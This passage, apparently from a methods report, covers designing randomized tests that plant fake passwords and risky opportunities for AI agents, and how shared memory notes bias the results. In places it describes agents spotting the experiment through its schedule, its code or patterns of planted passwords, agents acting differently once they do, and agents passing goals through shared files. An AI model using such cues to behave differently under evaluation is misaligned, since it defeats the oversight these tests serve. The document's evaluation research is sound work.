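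Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items under four algorithms, including one that recommended at random and one with perfect knowledge of each user's preferences. With shared data, the test sometimes overstated by almost ten times how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations. All three designs reduced the bias in comparisons between algorithms. When users' tastes fell into distinct groups, co-diversion generally left the least bias and clusters the most, although co-diversion was the most biased design for one pair of algorithms. Clusters did not, however, introduce an error in the opposite direction, as the divided designs sometimes did.

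They also examined a real test in which a recommender system promoted recent content in a quarter of countries. Among the control countries, those whose viewing habits overlapped more with the treated countries also watched more of the recent content. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern, so the influence seems to have run mainly from treated to control countries. They note that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof. A similar asymmetry seems likely in an injection study, because only injected agents have planted passwords to write about.

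#### How to divide a store

*MemLeak*, a study described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), tested three ways to stop an agent from retrieving another user's entries: splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval. Each prevented this in experiments with simulated users. But the survey also describes agents that passed goals to later agents through shared files when the memory tool was switched off. Agents with separate notes may therefore still leak information through a shared codebase, which is the argument for co-diversion, or randomizing those agents as a group.

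An experimenter could also divide memory by content, letting agents share ordinary lessons but holding back anything about planted passwords. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a similar system, which shares reusable experience between users but keeps each user's preferences separate. However, it is hard to recognize every entry that should be held back. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each exchange before storage to remove whatever applied to only one user. This reduced contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases, where the stored records included program code. A filter that caught nine warnings in ten would still leave measured uptake at about 1.06% after 25 encounters in a workgroup, as in the earlier calculation where one encounter in ten left a warning.

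#### Is a divided store too small?

The main objection to dividing memory is that agents in the study read fewer notes than agents in normal use. As with empty memory, this could make measured uptake too low or too high, depending on what the missing notes contain.

How much memory agents lose when a workgroup is split between experimental groups depends on how much of that memory is new. Suppose a workgroup has 26 weeks of notes when a four-week study begins. If both experimental groups keep all the old notes and each gets half of the new ones, each agent ends the study with the equivalent of 28 weeks of notes instead of 30, a loss of 7%. In a newly installed system with no old notes, the loss would be 50%.

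If only 5% of agents receive passwords and each group reads only its own new notes, the injected agents also have far fewer notes to read than the control agents, because their group is smaller. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, in which the company compares two equally small groups and leaves all other agents out of the analysis.

Agents left out of the experiment can still supply notes to those in it. In a workgroup of 25, the experimenter could choose 5 agents to receive a password and 5 as controls, and let the other 15 read only one another's new notes. Those notes contain no trace of the experiment, so each of the ten study agents can safely read them along with its own. Each study agent then has all the old notes and 64% of the new ones, from 16 of the 25 agents. Because the five injected agents can't read one another's new notes, each workgroup supplies five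 clean first encounters per round instead of one, and the company supplies 200 instead of 40.

This arrangement works only if agents can do their jobs without the missing notes. If one agent regularly finishes work that another began, hiding the earlier agent's notes will make the later agent repeat work or fail, and its behavior will no longer represent normal use. Agents that depend on one another this closely should stay in one group and receive the same assignment.

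## What if the whole deployment must be the unit?

Dividing the memory fails when agents regularly finish one another's work. Suppose the invented company replaces its 40 workgroup stores with one store that all 1,000 agents read and write, and any agent may pick up any task. A note by one injected agent can reach the other 999, and no grouping of agents would keep most of the reading inside the groups. A message channel open to every agent has the same effect. In either case, the whole deployment is the smallest unit that contains the interference.

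This leaves very few units, and they may differ a great deal. Suppose a developer has installed the same agent system for 12 customers and randomly chooses 6 of these deployments for injection. Without injection, an average of 4% of agents take a natural risky action in a week, but the customers' codebases and tools vary so much that this rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between deployments. However many agents each customer has, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is at least

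2 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1.15 points.

If injection truly halves the rate to 2%, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 2.6 points on either side of the estimate and will include zero more often than not. Adding agents per customer would not narrow the interval, because the design effect grows with the size of the unit.

With four deployments, two of them injected, only six assignments are possible, so the most extreme result in the predicted direction would occur by chance one time in six. With a single deployment there is no comparison group. If the company starts planting passwords in June, it can compare June only with earlier months, and a new model version or a difficult project may have changed the agents' behavior since then.

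### Turning injection on and off

A *switchback experiment* switches the treatment on and off over time for a whole deployment and compares the periods. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the method to studies around 1940 that alternated the diets of individual dairy cows. Ride-hailing companies now use it to test prices, because drivers under a new price rule affect drivers under the old one.

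For agents, the experimenter divides the study into blocks of time and tosses a coin at the start of each to decide whether it is "on" or "off". The software plants passwords in 5% of episodes during "on" blocks and in none during "off" blocks. The experimenter then compares how often agents take natural risky actions in the two kinds of block.

This comparison is meant to estimate the difference between leaving injection on permanently and never turning it on. It suits outcomes such as task success or natural risky actions, but it does not measure first-encounter uptake, because most encounters in a block with injection on may come after somebody has written a warning.

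Precision depends mainly on the number of independent assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 trip requests in blocks of 1,000, which gives only 20 independent assignments.

Switchbacks also require that future assignments have no effect on present outcomes. In Liu and Zhong's example, this would fail if a rider declined a trip because the company had announced a lower fare for the next block. An agent that found the injection schedule in a shared folder could likewise change its behavior before a block began, so agents must not have access to the schedule.

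### How long should a block be?

Agents can still read notes from an on block after the deployment switches to off. The *order* of this carryover, m, is the number of earlier periods whose assignments can affect the present outcome. If a period is a day and m is 2, Thursday's outcome can depend on the settings for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, count a period only if the setting has stayed the same for long enough. Let Y_t be the outcome in period t. Let A_t be 1 if injection was on in period t and in all m periods before it, and let B_t be 1 if injection was off in all of them. Their estimator averages the following quantity over periods m + 1 to T, where T is the length of the study:

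A_t × Y_t / P(A_t = 1) − B_t × Y_t / P(B_t = 1).

The probabilities depend on how often the coin is tossed. With m = 2 and a toss every day, three days in a row are all on with probability 1/8 and all off with probability 1/8, so only a quarter of the days count, each with a weight of 8. With a toss every two days, any three consecutive days involve just two tosses, so half the days count and the weight falls to 4. Much longer blocks would make nearly every day usable but leave few tosses.

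Bojinov and colleagues found the schedule with the smallest expected squared error in the worst case, assuming only that outcomes stay within some fixed limit. It uses a fair coin toss every m periods, except that the first and last blocks last 2m periods. In a 28-day study with m = 2, the tosses fall on days 1, 5, 7, 9 and so on up to day 25, so there are only 12 tosses even if the deployment has 1,000 agents.

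Underestimating the length of the carryover does more harm than overestimating it. In a simulation with 120 periods, a true carryover order of 2 and a true effect of 3, the designs for orders 2 and 3 both gave the right answer on average, but the design for order 3 had about 50% more variance. The design for order 1 gave an average estimate of 2, a third below the true effect.

The carryover order is hard to learn from data. Bojinov and colleagues propose running two experiments designed for different orders, either on two comparable units or far apart in time, and testing whether the estimates differ. In single simulated runs with a true order of 2, the test could not rule out an order of 1 with 120, 210 or 1,020 periods, but ruled it out with 2,010. If each period were a day, 2,010 periods would take more than five years.

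Liu and Zhong offer a test that needs only one series of blocks. It checks whether assignments more than a given number of periods old still matter, starting with the shortest horizon and stopping at the first one it cannot reject. The rejected horizons give a lower bound on how long carryover lasts. The test could easily miss a weak influence that persists for months.

This analysis leaves out one advantage of frequent switching. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* that when carryover is weak and disturbances last for several periods, rapid alternation improves precision because each disturbance affects both settings. When carryover is strong, less frequent switching works better. They treat each day as unaffected by the previous one, which is plausible for ride-hailing because few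 people order rides in the early morning, but not for agents whose stored notes persist overnight.

### When carryover fades without a fixed end

Hu and Wager assume that the system *mixes*, instead of assuming that carryover ends after a known number of periods. In a system that mixes, if two copies of a deployment run under the same setting from today, but only one has had a month of injection, they become more and more alike until their different pasts hardly matter. Mixing is *geometric* if the remaining influence of the past shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in every period. After d periods, at most a share exp(−d / t_mix) of that influence remains, where t_mix is the mixing time.

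*Burn-in* means excluding the first part of each block from the analysis because the system is still adjusting to its new setting. It is one form of *washout*, a period or reset meant to remove the effect of earlier assignments before new outcomes count.

Suppose the experimenter uses no burn-in and compares average outcomes in on and off blocks. Carryover from the previous block causes a bias proportional to 1/l for blocks of length l. Longer blocks reduce this bias but also reduce the number of tosses, T/l, so the random error grows as √(l/T). The two errors are of the same order when l is proportional to T^(1/3), which makes the total error of order T^(−1/3). Hu and Wager prove that no choice of block length and burn-in lets this simple comparison guarantee a faster rate for the effect over the whole study, unless that effect is stable over time. Without carryover, the error would be of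 order T^(−1/2).

Burn-in, which discards the data from the start of each block, can remove most of the bias without long blocks. Carryover from the previous block decays exponentially, so a burn-in proportional to log T is enough, where T is the length of the study. Each block only needs to be slightly longer than its burn-in. The error then shrinks roughly as (log T)^(1/2) T^(−1/2). Halving the error takes a study eight times as long without burn-in, but a little over four times as long with it.

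This faster rate applies to the effect on the days the estimator keeps. If injection has a different effect on the discarded days, the estimate does not capture it. Hu and Wager correct for this by using blocks where the coin toss gives the same result as the one before, which happens often. No switch takes place at the start of these blocks, so their early days are usable. The corrected estimator counts those days roughly double to stand in for the days it discards elsewhere, and it reaches the same faster rate for the effect over the whole study.

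A simulation of a ride-sharing service, based on New York taxi records, had 100 blocks of 4,000 seconds each. Discarding the first 800 seconds of each block cut the bias in the estimated effect on profit from 2.64 to 0.56 and the mean squared error from 13.65 to 7.46. Discarding 1,600 seconds cut the bias further, to 0.16, but raised the mean squared error to 8.26 because less data remained.

#### If the influence of notes halves every two days

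Suppose the company's memory software favors recent notes, so that the influence of stored traces halves every two days. After d days, a share (1/2)^(d/2) remains. It reaches 5% when

d = 2 × log₂(20) = 8.6 days.

Weekly blocks are therefore too short. With a half-life of two days, 8.8% of the earlier influence remains even at the end of the week, so no day in the block meets the 5% threshold. This threshold implies a burn-in close to the one the theory suggests. Hu and Wager use a burn-in of (t_mix/2) × log T. That half-life corresponds to a mixing time of 2.9 days, so their formula gives 8.5 days for a year of daily data.

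The next table assumes that 4% of agents take a natural risky action in a week if injection is never on and 2% if it is always on, so the true effect is a reduction of 2 percentage points. It also assumes that this effect works entirely through stored traces.

| Block length | Days discarded | Days counted per block | Blocks in a year | Expected estimate of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 7 | 52 | 1.25 points |
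| 1 week | 5 | 2 | 52 | 1.74 points |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 14 | 26 | 1.59 points |
| 2 weeks | 9 | 5 | 26 | 1.96 points |

Two-week blocks with nine days of burn-in nearly eliminate the bias, but a year then yields only 26 coin tosses and 130 days of usable data. A four-week pilot would contain two blocks, and the coin would assign both the same setting half the time.

A developer with several deployments can randomize each one's schedule separately. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) also balances the schedules, so that the same share of units is on at any time and every unit is on equally often. In simulations and on real e-commerce data, this gave much more precise estimates than randomizing every unit and period independently. The results assume that no unit's assignment affects another unit, so the deployments must not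 share a memory store.

### Do agents forget?

Hu and Wager's assumption rules out systems in which the effects of early actions accumulate or persist. In a ride-hailing network, these effects fade as drivers complete their trips, but agents' memory has no equivalent process unless its designers build one.

*Selective Forgetting* (2026) mentions an updating scheme modeled on the forgetting curve from human psychology. *FSFM* (2026) warns that harmful content can stay in memory indefinitely if there is no oversight or cleanup.

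New notes may reduce the influence of old ones even if nobody deletes anything, but this can take years. Suppose a note's influence is proportional to its share of all notes, and the store holds 26 weeks of notes when an agent writes a warning. After 8.6 more days of writing at the same pace, the warning still has about 95% of its original influence. Its influence would fall to 5% only when the store had grown to 20 times its size, which would take about 9.5 years. The percentage lost each week shrinks as the store grows, so the decline is not geometric.

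An old note may also seem to have lost its influence only because agents have had no reason to retrieve it. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget*, describe a memory system that keeps every observation in an archive and selects a small part of it for each question. If a user changes employers, the system leaves the old employer out of answers about the present, but a question about the user's past can bring it back. When the researchers stopped the system from bringing back entries it had left out, scores on three question sets fell by 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points.

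In a switchback, agents might therefore not read a warning about planted passwords during an off block, when they find few passwords. The experimenter might conclude that the warning's influence had faded. But the first password in the next on block would prompt an agent to search for notes about passwords, and the warning would influence agents as strongly as before.

#### Knowledge of the experiment

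The belief that somebody is planting passwords may last even longer than a warning about one of them. With the likelihood ratios used earlier, about 36 episodes without a password would cancel the evidence from one remembered password, but only if the agent's memory records uneventful episodes. Switching could even strengthen the belief, because passwords that appear for two weeks, vanish and then reappear look more like an experiment than passwords that appear at a steady rate. An agent that has found the injection software's code has conclusive evidence, which a period without passwords won't weaken.

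Burn-in fails if learning is irreversible. Suppose that 4% of agents take a natural risky action each week until the first on block, and that the notes from that block then hold the rate at 2% permanently. The company runs 26 two-week blocks, 13 of them off. The first block is off and the second is on. Only the first off block shows the original 4%, so the average over off blocks is

(1 × 4% + 12 × 2%) / 13 = 2.15%.

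The rate averages 2% in blocks with injection on, so the estimated reduction is 0.15 points instead of 2. Discarding more days would not help, because the rate is 2% every day from the third block onward, whether injection is on or off. A second year of blocks would shrink the estimate to about 0.08 points.

When carryover lasts as long as the study, Bojinov and colleagues' estimator avoids this bias only by discarding nearly all the data. It can use only days on which injection had been continuously on, or continuously off, since the study began. They warn that the variance typically becomes prohibitive when carryover lasts about as long as the study. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) covers designs for several units at once, but leaves to future work the case where carryover has no fixed end.

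### Designs that do not rely on forgetting

#### Restoring the store between blocks

The experimenter can restore a snapshot of the store at the start of every block, so no note from one block reaches the next. The company then loses the notes all 1,000 agents wrote during each block, which is a reason to keep blocks short. Restoring the store doesn't remove traces outside it. For example, employees may remember the stray passwords and mention them in later instructions.

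This works better for other outcomes than for uptake. Each restoration supplies only one encounter that is certain to be clean, so daily restorations would take almost three years to supply 1,000 of them. Where each measured episode can have its own copy of the store, it takes a week to get that many.

#### Counting only the first block

If the deployment cannot be restored, the experimenter can use only what happens before and during the first "on" block. With several deployments, the experimenter assigns each one once and compares the two groups, which gives the wide confidence intervals already described.

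With one deployment, the experimenter can randomize the date on which injection begins. In a 30-week study, the software could choose the starting week at random from weeks 6 to 25 and leave injection on until the end. The experimenter then calculates the change in natural risky actions at each of the 20 possible starting weeks. If injection had no effect, the largest drop would coincide with the real starting week only one time in 20. The test is valid even if the agents never forget, but it measures only one change in one deployment, and a new model version released in the same week could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

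#### Staggering the start across deployments

A *stepped-wedge* trial applies the same idea to several units. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes how researchers introduce the treatment to one group after another, in random order, until all have it. No group switches back, so none has to forget the treatment.

Suppose the developer with 12 customers starts injection in two more deployments each month. Planted passwords are then in 2 of the 12 deployments in the first month, 6 in the third, and all 12 in the sixth. There are about 7.5 million ways to assign the deployments to starting months, compared with 924 ways to choose 6 deployments out of 12 at once.

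*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes two ways of analyzing stepped wedge data. A *vertical* comparison is between deployments that have started injection and those that have not, in the same month. It preserves the randomization, and if all customers receive a new model version in April, both groups have it. A *horizontal* comparison is between each deployment and its own past. It removes stable differences between customers but mixes the effect of injection with everything else that changed over time.

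Researchers have not always handled such changes well. *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials* reviewed ten completed analyses published from 2010 to 2014. All ten used both kinds of comparison, but only six reported how the outcome changed over time, and one did not adjust for time.

The effect may also grow or shrink as injection continues. In the sixth month, a single average would combine the first two deployments, which have had half a year to collect notes, with the last two, which have just begun. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) extends its designs to treatments whose effects carry over several periods, estimating separate effects for the current period and earlier ones. An injection study could do the same to find out whether agents keep changing after their first month.

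Medical researchers often choose a stepped wedge because they expect the treatment to help and want every group to receive it eventually. That reason also applies to a monitoring notice that the developer intends to install everywhere. Planted passwords don't benefit customers, so the developer can leave two or three deployments without them throughout to allow a vertical comparison every month.

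Staggering cannot help within a single deployment where all workgroups share one store, because workgroups that start later would already have read notes from the earlier ones.

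## How can the choice be checked and made?

Every design so far depends on an assumption about which agents can read which traces, and an experimenter can test much of it. The five checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first needs only access to the stores, while the later ones affect how the experimenter makes the random assignments.

### Search the stores for planted objects

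If every planted password is unique, the experimenter can search for each one. The search should cover agents' memories, logs, caches, code repositories, message channels and shared package services. It should also include the server and file names that go with each password, because a note may mention those without the password. Searching the public web needs more care, since the query can leave a public trace.

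A match in the store of an injected workgroup shows that agents write about what they find. If the match is in the store of a workgroup without injections, it disproves the assumption that workgroups are separate. Access logs show whether another agent opened the entry before its own encounter with an injected opportunity. If no other agent opened it by then, the entry cannot have changed how those agents acted in their encounters.

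An exact search misses paraphrases, such as "never use credentials from backup scripts". A language model can read the notes and look for these, but it will overlook some. To estimate what share it misses, the experimenter can add 20 such notes to a copy of the store, which no agent reads, and have the model search that copy. If the model finds 15, the chance that it misses any one real trace is about 25%. The chance that it misses all of four traces is about 0.4% if the misses are independent.

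### Compare first encounters with later ones

A search finds traces but does not measure their effect. To measure it, the experimenter can compare uptake at each workgroup's first encounter with uptake at later encounters, using data the study already collects.

In the invented company, injecting 5% of episodes produces 40 first encounters and 960 later ones in a week. If every encounter leaves a warning, the uptake rate is 2% for first encounters and 0.5% for later ones, so the expected numbers of uptakes are 0.8 and 4.8. In 45% of weeks, no first encounter will lead to uptake. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fourfold difference in rates at the 5% significance level, the experimenter would need about 690 first encounters, which would take about 17 weeks if the stores were restored every week.

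A more frequent outcome makes the check practical. Suppose agents tell their user about the password in 30% of first encounters and 60% of later ones. After one week, the standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 30-point gap would be easy to detect. The gap would show that the store affects how agents respond to passwords, but not how much it changes uptake.

First encounters also come early in the week, when the tasks may differ, so it is fairer to compare encounters from the same time in different workgroups. After each workgroup has completed 20 episodes, about 36% of the stores should still be clean (0.95^20), and chance alone determines which ones. After 100 episodes hardly any are clean, so a lower injection rate leaves more time for the comparison.

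### Compare control agents near injections with those far away

Agents that never received an opportunity can also reveal leakage. The experimenter leaves some workgroups without injections and injects only some of the agents in the others. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) calls untreated members of a treated group *within-cluster controls* and members of untreated groups *pure controls*.

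If even one within-cluster control uses a planted password, that proves a leak. For natural risky actions, the experimenter has to compare averages. In the earlier invented table, 4% of agents in a workgroup without injections take such an action, compared with 2% of uninjected agents in a workgroup where 60% receive an opportunity.

Baird and colleagues derive the standard error of this comparison. Let N be the total number of agents, n the number per workgroup, V the variance of the outcome and ρ the correlation between two agents in the same workgroup. Let ψ be the share of workgroups without injections and f the share with injection rate p. The standard error is

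√{(V/N) × [nρ(1/f + 1/ψ) + (1 − ρ)(1/((1 − p)f) + 1/ψ)]}.

The first term in the square brackets depends on the number of workgroups in each condition, and the second depends on the number of agents in each condition. With half the 40 workgroups in each condition, p = 60% and ρ = 0.05, the standard error is about 2.1 points. The smallest difference that a one-week study has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times as large, or 5.9 points. Only 4% of agents take a natural risky action in the first place, so even a warning that stopped all of them would probably go undetected. Detecting the real difference of 2 points would take about 350 workgroups.

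### Vary the injection rate between workgroups

In a *randomized saturation design*, the experimenter randomly assigns each workgroup an injection rate, then randomly chooses which of its agents receive an opportunity. If uptake among injected agents changes with the rate, their colleagues' injections must be affecting them.

The two extremes of this design are randomizing single agents, which gives every workgroup the same rate, and randomizing whole workgroups, which gives each one a rate of 0% or 100%. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai and Pouget-Abadie, 2022) shows that one of these extremes is optimal for a simple comparison of averages when units do not affect one another. With interference, this no longer holds, and a mixture of rates may do better.

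Suppose 20 workgroups have one injected agent each (the low rate) and 20 have five (the high rate), and the agents work one after another, starting from a clean store. Expected uptake is 2% at the low rate and 0.8% at the high rate, because only the first of the five agents finds a clean store. Each round yields 20 injections at the low rate and 100 at the high rate. An experimenter would need about 58 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

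Baird and colleagues advise treating roughly equal numbers of individuals at each rate when outcomes within a group are hardly correlated. Giving 34 workgroups the low rate and 6 the high rate produces 34 injections at the low rate and 30 at the high rate, and cuts the number of rounds needed to about 46.

They also work out the best two rates for measuring how effects change with saturation, if the researcher cares equally about treated and untreated individuals. The rates should be symmetric around 50% and at least 71 points apart. For workgroups of 25 with ρ = 0.05, the formula gives 14% and 86%. These rates suit an injection study poorly, because 86% would fill the stores with notes about planted passwords. The experimenter should also include a very low rate, because first-encounter uptake lies at the bottom of the range.

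Extrapolating from higher injection rates is risky. In the earlier calculation, average uptake was about 1.4% at a 5% injection rate and 0.8% at 20%. A straight line through those points gives about 1.6% at a rate of zero, but the true value is 2%. Uptake falls steeply at first and then levels off, because only the first warning lowers it. Detecting this curve requires at least three rates.

The relevant treatment rate is the share treated among all agents that read the store, including those outside the study. Baird and colleagues cite a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighborhood and offered treatment to 80% of the sample, so the true rate was 20%. If 10 of a workgroup's 25 agents are eligible and 5 of those 10 receive a password, the true rate is also 20%, rather than 50%.

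Baird and colleagues show that varying the rate reveals spillover but makes the estimate of the average effect across all rates less precise.

### Run two randomizations side by side

An experimenter who is unsure whether to randomize agents or workgroups can do both. Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues call this "randomizing over randomized experiments" in *Detecting Network Effects*. A companion paper, *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017), sets out the method, which the team used on LinkedIn.

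The experimenter randomly divides the workgroups into two arms, then randomly assigns individual agents to treatment or control in one arm and whole workgroups in the other. Each arm produces an estimate of the treatment effect. If agents do not affect one another, both arms estimate the same quantity, and any difference between the estimates is due to chance.

Pouget-Abadie and colleagues require the gap to exceed about 4.5 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% without assuming anything about the gap's distribution. The usual normal approximation lowers the threshold to about 2, which makes real interference easier to detect but is less reliable with few workgroups.

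The method suits a treatment that a company might give to everyone, such as the notice about monitoring next to each stored password. Suppose the notice reduces natural risky actions by 0.5 points among agents that see it, and by another 1.5 points when all their colleagues see it too. If agents read only their own workgroup's notes, the estimated reduction will be about 0.5 points in the arm that randomizes single agents and about 2 points in the arm that randomizes workgroups.

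The gap depends on how well the groups match the channels. In the model that Pouget-Abadie and colleagues use, it equals the spillover multiplied by the average share of an agent's contacts inside its own group. If only 20% of contacts are inside, a spillover of 1.5 points produces an expected gap of 0.3 points.

Comparing the arms can also fail when a single warning is enough. For example, if one arm injects opportunities for 5 of the 25 agents in every workgroup and the other injects them for all the agents in a fifth of the workgroups, expected uptake is 0.8% in the first arm and 0.56% in the second. These rates are close to each other because shared notes have contaminated both arms, and both rates are far below 2%.

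*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a platform that runs the two randomizations together by default, partly because the noise that grouping adds can outweigh the bias it removes. Experimenters can then compare the results to judge whether grouping was worthwhile. *Optimizing cluster-based randomized experiments* (2018) adapts the idea to compare two ways of forming groups, such as by workgroup or by shared codebase. The method requires monotone interference, as when treating one unit can only raise its neighbors' outcomes. A store that contains both warnings and recipes violates that condition.

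### Randomization tests for small numbers of workgroups

Standard confidence intervals rely on approximations that can fail when only a few workgroups have each injection rate. A randomization test avoids these approximations by calculating how often the random assignment alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

Interference makes such a test harder to construct. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) illustrates the problem with five groups of five people. Two groups have a treatment rate of 60%, two have 20% and one has 0%. The researcher wants to know whether untreated people fare differently in the 60% groups than in the 20% groups.

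The researcher picks two untreated people at random from each of the four relevant groups and averages their outcomes within each group. If the rate makes no difference, these four averages would have been the same whichever two groups had the 60% rate. There are six ways to choose those two groups, and the p-value is the share of them that give a difference between the 60% groups and the other two at least as large as the real one. Repeating the whole random draw on paper would not work, because some of the untreated people would become treated and nobody knows what their outcomes would have been.

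As in the earlier case of four deployments, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. With three workgroups at each rate, there are 20 possible arrangements, so the minimum p-value is exactly 5%. Splitting the company's 40 workgroups evenly gives more than 100 billion arrangements, so a computer would sample them instead of going through them all.

The researcher must choose the same number of people from each group, whatever the group's treatment rate. An extension of the test compares treated people at different rates, the comparison an injection study needs for uptake. If some workgroups have one injected agent and others have five, the test can use only one injected agent from each, so it discards four-fifths of the data from the high-rate workgroups.

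Liu and colleagues checked the method in simulations based on a cash-transfer experiment with schoolgirls in Malawi, whose analysis covered 41 areas. When there was no spillover, a test at the 5% level should have wrongly detected it 5% of the time. Their test did so in 4.7–5.3% of cases, while a standard regression did so in 6.0–12.3%, depending on the outcome.

They also extend the test for spillover to other hypotheses. One is that spillover stays within a chosen limit for every unit, such as two extra tool errors per agent. Another is that no unit's outcome falls as the treatment rate rises. Rejecting either hypothesis shows that it is false for at least one unit, not that it is false on average.

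All these tests assume that groups do not affect one another and that, within a group, only the number of treated members matters, not which ones. An agent that assigns work to the others would violate the second assumption, because treating it would affect the group more than treating any other member.

### What a null result can miss

None of the tests found a significant result in the real data from Malawi, but Liu and colleagues state that this does not show there was no spillover. The same is true of a null result from any of the checks above, since each can miss leakage even in a large study.

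If a company-wide file spreads warnings to every workgroup, control agents near and far from injections will behave alike, and so will agents in workgroups with low and high injection rates. The effects of warnings and recipes can also cancel each other out. A check that ends after a week cannot detect the effect of a note that an agent first retrieves in the second month.

An experimenter can test the check by writing a warning into a few randomly chosen stores and seeing whether the planned analysis detects its effect. If it doesn't, a null result in the main study means little. Any report of a null result should give the smallest effect the check was likely to detect, such as the 5.9 points calculated above.

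Using a check to decide how to analyze the same data can also make the results unreliable. If a check has a 20% chance of detecting a serious leak, a team that treats agents as independent whenever the check finds nothing will do so in 80% of studies with such a leak. Yanagi (2026), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, shows that choosing a model or hypothesis this way can invalidate the later test, even if that test would have been valid on its own.

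Yanagi's remedy compares the observed result only with random assignments that would have led to the same decision in the first test. If the first test detects spillover, the second test allows for it. Otherwise, the second test assumes there is none, which the first test doesn't prove. A simpler precaution is to run the check in a pilot, use it to choose the unit and the analysis, and base the main result only on new data.

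### Matching the unit to the interference

Guidance on randomized trials in AI evaluation is beginning to address this choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "aligning the unit of randomization with the interference structure". It lists a "confounded randomization unit" among the threats to a trial's validity, and gives the example of a study that randomizes teammates separately even though they talk to one another, and then overstates the precision of its results.

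These principles concern trials that give some people access to an AI system and measure how it changes their performance. In opportunity injection, the subjects are agents, but the advice about units still applies because it is based on how influence spreads between subjects. In one of the guidelines' examples, an employee shares AI-generated templates with untreated colleagues, much as an agent might share a note.

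Two of the framework's other recommendations are useful for injection studies: fixing the model version for the duration of the trial and requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims. A randomization test comparing two injection rates could reach that threshold with five workgroups at each rate, which allow 252 arrangements, but not with four. The framework's developers have not yet piloted it or run a systematic community review.

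Only software subjects can be restored to an earlier state, and the principles do not cover this option. It changes the choice of unit considerably, as a comparison of designs for the invented company shows.

### Weighing bias against random error

Injecting 1,000 episodes a week with live stores gives an expected uptake of 0.56% if every encounter leaves a warning. The bias is therefore −1.44 points. The standard error is only 0.24 points, and the *root-mean-square error*, which combines the two, is

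√(1.44² + 0.24²) = 1.46 points.

Measuring one encounter per workgroup removes the bias but leaves only 40 encounters a week, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The table also includes two designs from earlier sections. In one, each workgroup has five injected agents that cannot read one another's new notes. In the other, each measured episode starts from its own snapshot.

| Design | Encounters a week | Bias (points) | Total error after 1 week (points) | Total error after 3 weeks (points) |
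|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of episodes, live stores | 1,000 | −1.44 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| One encounter per workgroup | 40 | 0 | 2.21 | 1.28 |
| Five separated agents per workgroup | 200 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| One snapshot per measured episode | 1,000 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

These figures assume that the company restores all live stores every week, and that encounters are independent apart from the warnings. The snapshot design is the most accurate from the start. If snapshots and separated notes are both impossible, the choice is between the designs in the first two rows. The biased design has the lower error for the first two weeks, but the unbiased one becomes more accurate in the third. If only one encounter in ten left a warning, the unbiased design would become more accurate in the sixth week instead.

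The experimenter can get some of both from the first design by analyzing each workgroup's first encounter separately, but nearly all of those encounters would fall early in the week. If each workgroup gets only one password, the software can place it at a random time, so that the passwords across workgroups cover the whole week.

#### Why the lower error does not settle it

Root-mean-square error gives the same weight to an estimate that is 1 point too low as to one that is 1 point too high, but the two are not equally bad for a safety decision. Suppose the company will let its agents handle real credentials only if the upper 95% confidence limit for uptake is below 1%. The true rate is 2%, so the agents should fail.

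In the first week, the biased design would pass them about 34% of the time, because four or fewer uptakes in 1,000 encounters put the calculated limit below 1%. The design with 40 encounters could not pass them. Its estimate may be further from the truth, but its wide interval shows the uncertainty, whereas the biased design produces a narrow interval around the wrong value.

If shared notes mostly encourage uptake, the bias makes agents look riskier than they are. A company might accept that bias and some unnecessary restrictions as a result, but it would first need evidence about the bias's direction.

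### When no agent takes the opportunity

With 40 clean encounters and a true rate of 2%, the study will record no uptake 45% of the time. Such a result does not mean that the rate is zero. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the value of u for which 40 refusals in a row have a probability of 5%:

(1 − u)^40 = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%.

The study therefore shows only that uptake is probably below about 7.2%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters.

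| To show that uptake is below | Clean encounters needed, all without uptake | Weeks at 40 a week | Weeks at 1,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 149 | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 | 3 |

Only clean encounters count toward these totals. Suppose uptake is 2% at each workgroup's first encounter and warnings then prevent it completely. A study with 1,000 encounters in 40 workgroups would again record no uptake 45% of the time. An experimenter who then treated all 1,000 encounters as independent and clean would report an upper limit of 0.3%, well below the true 2%. The correct upper limit, based on the 40 first encounters, is 7.2%.

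Repeated encounters in the same workgroup may also add less information than they seem to. If an agent's response depended entirely on its workgroup's codebase and old notes, four weeks of encounters in the same 40 workgroups would provide no more information than one week of them, and the limit would stay at 7.2%.

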